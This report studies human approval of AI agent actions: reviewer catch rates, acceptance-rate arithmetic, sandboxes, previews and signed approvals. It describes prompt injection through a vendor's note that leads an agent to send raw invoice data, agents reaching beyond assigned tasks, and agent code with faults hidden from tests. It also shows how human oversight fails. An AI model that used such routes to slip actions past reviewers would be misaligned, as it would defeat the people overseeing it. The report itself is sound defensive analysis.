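The threat players missed most often, 64.7% of the time, was a command that runs a script by name. The name sounded routine, but the script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt, so most players either didn't read or didn't understand them. Attackers can also word a request to make a harmful action look ordinary.

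### Requests that go beyond the task

Some actions are wrong only because they violate the user's instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

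Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt that briefly described the action, volunteers approved 55% of the requests that broke the instructions and 92% of those that didn't.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One of the seven was reading the user's bank transactions to help budget for a trip. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach.

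Some approvals that Yan counts as failures may not have been mistakes. When asked about each action, 88% of participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Many users would probably welcome the call, even though they hadn't requested it.

People also miss faults in work that an agent has finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each work on six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the visible tests didn't detect. The programmers found and fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were wouldn't have identified most of the failures.

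| Test | How common the harmful cases were | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden faults | Two tasks in six | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | One request in two | 45% |
| Yan, every action approved | Seven actions in 18 | 60% |
| scalex.dev | About one command in three | 66% |

The lowest rate comes from the test in which harmful requests were rarest. People may stop looking for things they seldom see, but the tests differ in too many other ways to prove that this is the cause. Harmful requests are probably much rarer in practice than in any of these experiments, so the higher rates in the table may overstate how well people judge requests at work.

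Supervision has had better results with agents that operate websites. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) covers "dark patterns", page designs that manipulate people, such as a costly option selected by default. It reports that in 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. However, they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices.

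### Older research on warnings and automation

People often accepted consent screens without reading them long before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite 2010 research in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate, and a 2012 study in which few phone users read or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. They also cite a more hopeful result from Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser security warnings, which found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

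A second line of research concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion instead of looking for independent evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the wider problem to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Automating routine work turns people into supervisors, who then lose the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later researchers found that reliable automation makes people monitor it less closely.

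People answering approval prompts are prone to both fatigue and excessive trust, because the agent has already suggested an action and they may have accepted dozens of good suggestions that day. The two problems need different remedies. Reducing the number of prompts should reduce fatigue, but a person who trusts the agent too much may defer to it even on the first prompt of the day.

### What a 97% acceptance rate means

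Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, compared with 93% in an earlier figure. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were harmless, so such numbers don't prove that people aren't paying attention, though critics often cite them as proof.

Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer rejects. The acceptance rate is

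(1 − h)(1 − f) + h(1 − d).

Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of requests, and someone who approves everything without reading would accept 100%. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the acceptance rate about how well a reviewer spots harmful requests. If harmful requests are that rare, users who accept 97% are mostly rejecting harmless actions, perhaps because they would prefer a different approach.

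Anthropic reports that people reject 3% of single actions but 39% of plans, in which Claude sets out its approach before starting. It treats the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single action such as running the tests.

Repeated approval isn't good evidence that someone trusts an agent. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference, and that software shouldn't turn them into lasting permissions.

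Better evidence of inattention comes from planted commands and how people avoid prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

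In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other users, 67% said the same, a difference that could be due to chance. A company therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully will also review approval requests carefully.

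Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more casually. This is still only an association, and it relies on developers describing their own habits accurately.

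### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with agents, they more often let them act without approval, but they also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

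Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stopping it when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more skeptical reading, noting that these users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones. Both descriptions fit the data, which don't measure how closely users watched during the 91% of turns when they didn't intervene.

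Most interruptions also have little to do with security. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

Interrupting an agent works well when it is spending 20 minutes on the wrong approach, but poorly when a payment or deletion takes one second. Experienced users have in effect moved from level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the agent waits for approval, to something closer to level 7, where it acts and then tells them. An organization can allow this for most work and still require approval for the few actions that nobody could interrupt in time.

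### Ten thousand requests

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests in a month, 10 of them harmful. If the company holds all 10,000 requests for human review and the reviewers catch 35% of the harmful ones, they stop 3.5 on average.

Now suppose fixed rules like those described earlier select 500 requests for review, including nine of the harmful ones, and let the rest through. If reviewers catch 90% of the harmful requests they see, they stop 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 of them. That is more than twice as many as before, with a twentieth of the reviews.

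The result depends on two assumptions, which the table varies.

| Requests reviewed | Harmful ones included | Catch rate | Harmful ones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10 | 35% | 3.5 |
| 500 chosen by rules | 9 | 90% | 8.1 |
| 500 chosen by rules | 9 | 35% | 3.15 |
| 500 chosen by weaker rules | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 500 chosen at random | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 |

If people are no more attentive with 500 requests than with 10,000, the company saves a lot of work but stops slightly less harm than before. When the 500 include nine of the ten harmful requests, reviewers have to catch more than 39% of those nine for the company to stop more harm than before. If reviewers catch 90% of the harmful requests they see, the rules have to find at least four of the ten. The example also treats all harmful requests as equally bad, so it understates the harm if the one the rules miss is the $500,000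 transfer.

In the experiments described here, people never reached a catch rate of 90%. The best result, 76% from Hossain and colleagues, would stop 6.8 of the ten. Anthropic's rates are lower. Tired reviewers who catch 5% would stop 0.5 of the ten, while ten fresh reviewers with 50 requests each, catching 17%, would stop about 1.5. Selection would therefore triple the number stopped, but most of the harm would still get through.

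Selecting which requests people review gives them more time for each one, which could make the 90% more realistic. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds to answer an ordinary prompt. At that speed, 10,000 requests take about 45 hours. If people reviewed only 500 requests in the same time, they would have more than five minutes for each, long enough to open an invoice or call a colleague.

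### Can approval scale to thousands of agents?

Some security writers think human approval has already failed as a safeguard. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* calls it a formality that users push through to get on with their work. It challenges the assumption behind much of agent security that a person will be present, attentive and well informed. Anthropic makes the related point that approving each step becomes less practical as tasks get longer.

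Rough arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each making 100 tool calls a day. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. Reviewing all 100,000 calls at that pace would take about 920 hours a day, or 115 people working eight-hour shifts without a break.

The usual reply is that people should review only the few actions with serious consequences. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. Developers seem to want something similar, since 65% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

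The number of irreversible actions may be manageable. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's service for developers, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents make 100,000 calls a day would have 800 irreversible ones to review, which would take one person about seven and a half hours. That person would be exhausted long before finishing. If nobody handled more than 50 requests a day, the company would need 16 reviewers, each spending about half an hour a day.

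This makes the reply plausible for 1,000 agents, but with 10,000 agents, the company would need 160 reviewers unless it also reduced how many consequential actions each agent takes. Claude estimated the 0.8% from a sample in which almost half the calls were for software engineering. Agents that pay suppliers would probably have a much higher share. Some reversible actions are also worth reviewing, because an organization may not notice the harm in time to reverse it.

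Companies could instead hand most approvals to automated reviewers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only constant prompts or review by a model over which the user has little or no control. Fixed permissions are a third option, and they don't depend on anyone's attention. Anthropic says it has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what agents can do rather than supervising what they do.

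### Fewer prompts

A sandbox like the one Codex uses is the most direct way to reduce the number of prompts. In Claude Code's version, the operating system confines commands to certain folders, and a separate program controls which servers they can contact. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts, so a harmless-looking script can't get around them.

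The sandbox needs to limit both network and file access, because an agent could use open network access to send out any secret it can read, or open file access to tamper with the system and escape.

The 84% figure measures interruptions and doesn't show whether people examine the remaining 16% of prompts more carefully. The evidence on that is mixed. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that shorter runs of prompts help, but Yan's results are less encouraging.

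Yan compared three arrangements. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve everything | Model refers some | Standing rules |
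|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The second group saw the same seven bad requests among fewer good ones, the approach recommended in the 10,000-request example, but was no better at rejecting them. After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything.

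The rules themselves allowed little of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and people approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but that can't be tested with Yan's design. The group was also asked only about overreach that its own rules hadn't already allowed or blocked, so the 67% is hard to compare with the other two figures.

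The simulated day took about two minutes, too short for much fatigue to set in, so Yan's results don't rule out a benefit from fewer requests over a full working day. But they are evidence against assuming that people will judge requests well just because the number was cut from eighteen to ten.

### Previews

Hossain and colleagues tested how much previews help by giving four groups of 20 people different approval screens.

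| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last screen shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still has to decide whether this breaks the user's instructions.

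Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last change, from a log to a statement of the effect, reduced bad approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range is from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement didn't appear to help when the violation depended on a chain of steps. In those cases, people approved seven of 30 bad requests with either screen.

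A preview of an action's effects can help only if it is accurate. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software that finds these effects, and it detected 89% of violations. A reviewer who relies on the preview may be more likely to approve the violations the software misses.

Software can try out commands whose effects are hard to predict before they are approved. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running each command in a sandbox that can be restored to its earlier state, then judging whether the observed effects fit the task. If the approver rejects the command, the software undoes the changes and gives the agent a reason. This works better for file changes than for payments or emails, which affect systems outside the sandbox.

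### Required reasons and delays

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that interrupt a quick judgment and make people think. Doctors, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong. However, stricter versions of these steps were less pleasant to use.

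*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulation in conversations with a chatbot. A simple, well-timed warning changed people's behavior, but adding a step that made them reflect removed any detectable benefit. The group given that step complied with the manipulation most often.

Neither experiment involved approving an agent's actions, so both offer only indirect guidance. Requiring a reason seems most useful when the approver has to look at evidence outside the request to give one. For example, an approver could be asked "Who confirmed the new account number?", and someone could check the answer later. If the form only has a box labeled "Reason for approval", approvers will probably write something uninformative, such as "fine".

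Even less evidence supports a forced delay, such as an approve button that stays inactive for ten seconds. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. But they spent that time reading and testing the code, and some of it fixing the fault once they had found it. Someone waiting for a button can look at their phone instead of reviewing the request. A ten-second delay on each of 10,000 requests also adds up to nearly 28 hours.

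### Planted test requests

An organization can also mix fake harmful requests in with the real ones, to keep approvers alert and measure how many they catch. The nearest evidence on alertness comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who included some tasks where the agent's code failed visibly. Programmers fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

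The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a test request would sharpen attention only briefly, and an organization would have to use so many of them that reviewing them would become a burden.

The benefit of feedback may last longer. Halfway through the study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their first three solutions had done. The programmers fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first half and 51% in the second, because they aimed their checks better rather than checking more often. Practice could explain some of the gain, since the study had no comparison group without feedback.

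Planted requests can show what share of bad requests a reviewer catches, which the acceptance rate can't. The estimate is rough when there are few tests. A reviewer who catches seven of 20 planted requests has a measured rate of 35%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. Pooling results across a team gives a better estimate and avoids judging one person on a handful of tests.

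The planted test requests should resemble the harmful requests the organization fears, because people who spot an obviously destructive command may still miss a changed account number. The approval gate must also block every planted request, even if everyone approves it.

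## Which approval method suits which action

A person who overlooks a changed account number can approve the transfer just as easily with a hardware key as with a mouse click. The approval method matters when an attacker tries to forge an approval, reuse an old one or alter the action after it has been approved.

### Six methods compared

The ratings below apply when a gate outside the agent, which the agent can't bypass, holds the action until someone approves or rejects it. The columns on compromise and theft show whether each method still prevents false approvals when an attacker controls the agent, controls the approver's computer or has copied the approver's login session.

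| Method | Proves who approved | Binds the exact action | Compromised agent | Compromised computer | Stolen session | Evidence a third party can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click in the agent's interface | Weakly | In the gate's records | Sometimes | No | No | Logs only |
| Chat or email | Weakly | In the gate's records | Sometimes | No | No | Logs only |
| Phone push with a typed number | Fairly well | In the gate's records | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Logs only |
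| Synced passkey | Well | In the signature | Yes | Partly | Yes | Signature |
| Device-bound hardware key | Very well | In the signature | Yes | Partly | Yes | Signature and proof of the device |
| Hardware keys held by two people | Very well, for both | In both signatures | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Two signatures and proof of the devices |

An approval click shows only that someone used a logged-in account. The approval gate can store the action's digest with the click and refuse the action if it is later altered, but anyone who can edit the gate's records can change both the click and the digest. When an agent is compromised, a click is reliable only if the agent can't control the approver's browser or desktop.

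Chat and email are weak ways to approve an action if the agent can read or send messages as the approver. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibit email for out-of-band authentication because a password alone may open the mailbox and attackers can intercept or reroute messages. A typed "yes" in a chat thread may not show which of two requests it answers. Both channels work well for notifying an approver if the message links to a page that requires stronger proof.

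A phone push protects better against a compromised computer because the phone can show the action's details on a screen the malware doesn't control. A forged invoice on the computer could still mislead the approver, so the rating is "mostly". To confirm an approval, an outsider usually has to trust the push provider's logs.

The passkey and hardware-key ratings assume that the service derives the challenge from the action and asks for a new signature each time. Malware on the computer can't produce that signature on its own, but it can show one transfer and have the approver sign another. A phone push shows the action on a separate screen, so it can be safer in this respect than a hardware key plugged into an infected laptop. A passkey on the phone provides both the signature and the separate screen.

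Two approvers improve on this only if they read the request on different computers and rely on different sources. Bybit's signers had separate keys but all trusted the same altered website.

### Key strength and action binding

Suppose the financial controller logs in with a hardware key at 9 a.m. and clicks "approve" on a transfer at 4 p.m. The approval is still just a click, even though a strong key secured the login. NIST allows a login session to last up to 12 hours even at its highest assurance level, although it recommends ending the session after 15 minutes of inactivity. It also warns services not to treat an access token as a sign that the user is present.

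| | Key used only to log in | Key signs the exact transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Synced passkey | A thief with the session can approve any transfer | A changed account number voids the approval, but someone who breaks into the approver's cloud account may be able to sign |
| Hardware key | A thief with the session can approve any transfer | A changed account number voids the approval, and a thief needs both the device and its PIN to sign |

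Synced passkeys and hardware keys have identical entries for login, so replacing one with the other would not fix this weakness. A company that already uses passkeys should first use them to sign individual actions, which takes development work but no new devices.

### NIST's three levels

NIST grades logins by authentication assurance level (AAL). The levels don't cover approvals of particular actions, but they are a useful guide to the strength of the approver's key. A "factor" is something a person knows, has or is, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint.

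| Requirement | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | One | Two | Two |
| Resistance to fake websites | Not required | The service must offer it | Required |
| A deliberate act for each login | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Keys that can leave the device | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Longest session | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours |

A phone push with a typed code can meet AAL2 if the person also enters a password or unlocks the authenticator with a PIN or fingerprint. It doesn't protect against fake websites, because a criminal's copy of the login page can pass on the real code. US federal agencies must require their staff to use a method that does, so push isn't enough for those employees.

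A properly managed synced passkey can meet AAL2 and resist fake websites. AAL3 requires a key that can't leave its hardware. A security key with a PIN can qualify if it also meets NIST's rules on cryptographic testing.

Each NIST authentication level describes one person's login, so having two approvers doesn't qualify for a higher level. NIST acknowledges that technical controls can do little about people who deliberately share their credentials.

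### Phone pushes and typed numbers

The simplest push notification offers two buttons, "approve" and "deny". An attacker with someone's password can keep sending requests until that person approves one just to make them stop. ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* notes that these requests often arrive at unsociable hours.

One attempted fix shows a code on both the computer and the phone and asks the user to approve only if the codes match. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) had 65 people each complete 24 logins, some of them attacks. Participants accepted more than 95% of the genuine logins but also about half of the fraudulent ones. Six-character codes worked no better than four-character codes.

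NIST no longer accepts asking users to compare codes on two devices, because they may approve without comparing them. It also rejects asking users to pick the right code from a short list, because they can guess. NIST requires the user to transfer the code from one device to the other, for example by typing it or scanning a QR code. Microsoft says typing the code prevents accidental approvals, and it now requires number matching for all push notifications in its Authenticator app, according to ITPro.

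NIST requires codes of at least six digits that work only once and expire within ten minutes. Commercial number matching can use shorter codes, and Route Fifty's *Why you need phishing-resistant MFA* (2022) describes users copying "two or three numbers". Someone who types a random two-digit code to get rid of a prompt has a 1 in 100 chance of letting the attacker in, compared with 1 in a million for six digits. *Implementing Number Matching*, a fact sheet from the US cyber security agency CISA, recommends number matching as an interim measure for organizations that can't yet adopt a method that resists fake websites.

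When an agent proposes a payment overnight, there may be no login screen to show the number the approver must type. The gate could show the number on an approval page beside the payee and account. Typing it would then prove that the approver had the page open, but not that they had read the page.

A better question might be "What are the last four digits of the supplier's account?", with those digits hidden in the request. A controller who looked up Harlow Steel in the company's records would type 4471, and the gate would block a transfer to the account ending in 9026. This check would need testing with real approvers, and it would fail if an attacker had already changed the supplier's record.

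### Synced passkeys or hardware keys

With synced passkeys, a person who loses a phone can still sign with a tablet or laptop, but an attacker also has more places to look for the key. NIST lists three main risks: people may share the key, an attacker may break into the cloud service that copies it, or someone may get into the cloud account through its recovery process.

A company can reduce these risks by requiring employees to use accounts and devices it manages. It can then prevent them from copying work keys to a family tablet, for example. NIST requires this kind of control for federal agencies' own staff, but a shop that needs approval for its customers' purchases can't manage their phones.

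Hardware keys avoid the copying risks of synced passkeys, but both have to be cancelled separately at each service, because each service stores its own public key for the approver. A company that uses one central login service only needs to remove a lost key there.

Synced passkeys seem sufficient for refunds and ordinary software releases, where many people need to approve actions and the possible loss is limited. Hardware keys make more sense when a single signature could release a very large payment or give an agent control of a critical system. A company that requires hardware keys should refuse any key that WebAuthn flags as copyable. A second flag, which shows whether the key has been copied so far, gives weaker assurance because the owner may copy it later.

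### Response times and costs

| Method | Enrollment | If the device is lost | Away from the desk | Whether the receiving service can verify the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Ordinary account | Log in on another device | Needs access to the agent's application | No, it trusts the gate |
| Chat or email | Ordinary account | Log in on another device | Easy | No, it trusts the gate |
| Phone push | Install an app and register the phone | Register another phone | Needs the phone and a connection | Usually not, it trusts the provider |
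| Synced passkey | Register once with each service | Use another synced device | Easy | Yes, if it supports signed actions |
| Hardware key | Deliver and register a main key and a spare | Use the spare and cancel the lost key | The approver must carry the key | Yes, if it supports signed actions |
| Two people with hardware keys | The same, for at least three people | Ask another eligible person | Hardest to arrange | Yes, if it also checks that the signers are different people |

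The best data on response times come from logins. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) analyzed nine months of records from 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, who used the Duo phone app. The median time to answer a push notification was about seven seconds. About 4.35% of attempts with a correct password failed at the Duo stage, mostly because the request timed out. In a survey of 57 users, 25 had experienced such a failure, and 16 of those hadn't had their phone with them.

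The participants, nearly all students, had just typed their passwords, so they were expecting the request. Average responses were fastest between 3 and 5 a.m., presumably because anyone logging in at that hour was already awake. These figures therefore don't show how long a company would wait for a sleeping manager to respond.

Reading a request also takes longer than tapping a button. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people needed a median of 33 seconds with the best approval screen. Calling a supplier takes minutes, so Duo's one-minute limit at Irvine would be too short for the Harlow Steel transfer. Prapty and Tsudik cite a study of contactless tokens and payment cards in which logins took 11 to 35 seconds, so the choice of device probably matters less than the time spent checking the request.

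Neither experiment timed approvals by two people. If each person independently failed to answer 4.35% of the time, 8.5% of requests that needed both approvals would fail.

Kaul promotes hardware approval without giving a price or any support costs. If a key costs $50, buying two for each of the 16 reviewers in the earlier example of 1,000 agents would cost $1,600. Those reviewers each spend half an hour a day on approvals, which costs $480 a day in total at $60 an hour, so their time would cost more than the keys by the fourth day. Shipping, training and help with lost keys would add to the cost. The company can estimate those from its records for laptops and phones, but should get a current quote for the keys.

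### Recovery after a lost key

NIST advises people to keep at least two ways to log in and requires services to cancel a lost key promptly. A spare key is useful only if the approver has already registered it and keeps it apart from the main one. Remote staff need a spare at home because a replacement may take days to arrive.

Account recovery can undo the benefit of a strong key. For most AAL3 accounts, NIST allows recovery with two codes obtained in different ways, such as one printed at enrollment and one sent by email. The person can then register a new hardware key. Although NIST bars email for out-of-band authentication, it allows emailed recovery codes that last up to 24 hours. An agent that can read the controller's mailbox could therefore obtain one of the two codes.

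Only accounts at NIST's highest level of identity checking need a biometric comparison with the sample the person gave at enrollment. A company can be stricter for approvers of large payments. It could have a colleague confirm the person's identity by video or in person, then block the newly registered key from approving large transfers for a day. The real owner, who must be notified of the recovery, would then have time to object.

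### Accessibility

Some approvers can't easily use certain methods. In *Broken Access*, Akanda, Mahdad and Saxena (2025) tested 12 login methods with six screen readers, which read a display aloud for blind users. Some of the screen readers read the code "123 456" as "one hundred twenty-three, four hundred fifty-six", which is hard to copy.

During logins with a hardware key, the screen reader JAWS read out the computer's security prompt but left out the name of the service requesting the login. ChromeVox, which works inside the browser, couldn't read the prompt. When the researchers placed false text over a genuine transaction, JAWS, Dolphin and ChromeVox read the false text, while NVDA read the real details.

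When Google sent push notifications to a phone, each new one replaced the last, so a user could answer an attacker's request thinking it was their own. Someone approving actions for several agents could confuse two requests in the same way even without an attacker, which is a reason to include the action's details in every notification.

The researchers ran these tests themselves, without blind participants, so the tests can show faults in the software but not how often people would make mistakes. A company should test its approval screen with the people who will use it and offer an equally strong alternative. NIST also requires a non-biometric option for anyone who can't or doesn't want to use a fingerprint or face scan.

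### What the receiving service must check

A signature is most valuable when the service that carries out the action verifies it. In Ganesan's design, the service can leave policy decisions to a company's login server but must do the cryptographic checks itself.

Few existing services are likely to support this. Ganesan proposes adapters for common developer tools, including the login mechanisms of the version-control program git. If a bank accepts only ordinary payment requests, the company's gate has to verify the signatures instead, and the signatures then can't protect against someone who steals the gate's credentials. A company should ask its bank or software supplier which signatures they can verify before buying keys for that purpose.

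### Alternatives to a stronger signature

A stronger signature helps against forged and altered approvals, but not when an authorized person approves the wrong action, which happened often in the experiments on human review. Three other measures can limit the harm from these mistakes.

Making the action reversible is better when the organization can restore everything that matters and will notice the damage in time. The agent must not be able to delete the backup. This works for files and many database changes, but not for leaked data.

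Limiting an agent's permissions is better when it rarely needs the dangerous part of its access. For example, a company could let its payment agent pay only accounts the company has paid before. A person would add new accounts through a separate system, so text hidden in an invoice couldn't lead the agent to pay a new one.

It is better to delay an approved action when someone may learn something useful during the wait. For example, a supplier might return a call, or a bank might flag the account. The delay should follow approval rather than replace it, because if an action proceeds unless someone vetoes it, a lost notification lets it through without review. The gate should repeat its checks when the delay ends.

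### Deleting files on a developer's laptop

When a coding agent clears old files from a project, the best protection is to save regular snapshots somewhere the agent can't reach and have it move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. The developer then needs to approve only permanent deletions and changes outside the project. A click is enough for these, because the developer is already at the computer.

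For example, if a project contains 20 hours of unsaved work at $60 an hour, a bad deletion costs $1,200. Hourly snapshots would limit the loss to about $60, a reduction of 95%. A prompt that catches 14% of dangerous commands, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, would reduce the expected loss by only 14%.

A hardware key would add little when an agent requests permission to delete files on a developer's laptop. An ordinary laptop doesn't require a signature to delete a file, so malware running under the developer's account could delete the files directly.

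If the developer is away, the agent should leave the files in the holding folder and continue with other work. Even with snapshots, the developer could lose up to an hour's changes, or discover the damage only after the useful snapshots have expired. Snapshots also don't help if the agent sends a private file to someone else.

### A large bank transfer

For the $500,000 payment to Harlow Steel, two people should sign the exact transfer with device-bound keys on separate computers. One should check the purchase order while the other calls the supplier on a number from older records. The bank should verify the signatures if it can.

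Kaul lists payments to new counterparties among the actions that need human authorization. A payment to an existing supplier's new account deserves the same caution, because fraudsters often pretend that a supplier has changed banks. A company that owes a supplier $500,000 could first send $5,000, call the supplier to confirm that it arrived, and pay the rest the next day. If the call revealed that the account belonged to a thief, the company would lose 1% of the full amount.

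When one approver is unavailable, a third eligible person with a registered key can take over. If nobody else can approve, the payment should wait, even if this means paying a late fee. Falling back to email would give an attacker a reason to make the approvers unreachable.

Two signatures can't rule out dishonesty or a shared mistake. Both approvers might believe the same forged letter, or an employee at the supplier might be part of the fraud. If the bank can't verify the signatures, anyone who takes over the company's approval gate could send a payment without them.

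### An urgent rollback at night

Suppose a new version of a company's software starts failing at 3 a.m. The agent requests permission to restore the previous version, but no approver is awake. The usual rule of blocking an action when nobody answers would leave the broken version running.

The company can solve this by approving the rollback in advance. When people approve a release, they can also sign a mandate that lets the agent return to the previous version once, within the next 24 hours, if specified health checks fail. AWS similarly advises limiting standing approvals to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and either excluding higher-risk actions or having people reconfirm them regularly. Signing a new mandate with each release provides that reconfirmation.

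Under the earlier formula, waking someone is worthwhile when p × d × L > c. Suppose the outage costs $200 a minute and an approver needs 20 minutes to wake up and respond, so c is $4,000. Suppose also that a harmful rollback would cost $100,000 and that the approver would catch 70% of harmful rollbacks. Asking then pays only if more than about 6% of rollbacks are harmful. A well-tested rollback should be safer than that, but the company has to check this with its own systems.

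If the rollback falls outside the mandate, the gate should call the on-call engineer and then a second person. Meanwhile, the agent could turn off the new feature or make the service read-only, if people approved those steps in advance. The agent's software must also be able to wait for approval. On one AWS service, an agent loses its session after 15 minutes if waiting blocks its health checks.

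Restoring the old version can still cause harm. The old version may be unable to read data that the new one has saved, or it may contain a security flaw that the new one fixed. An attacker could trigger the health checks to bring that flaw back. The mandate should therefore exclude security fixes and releases that change the database's structure, so some failures will have to wait for a person.
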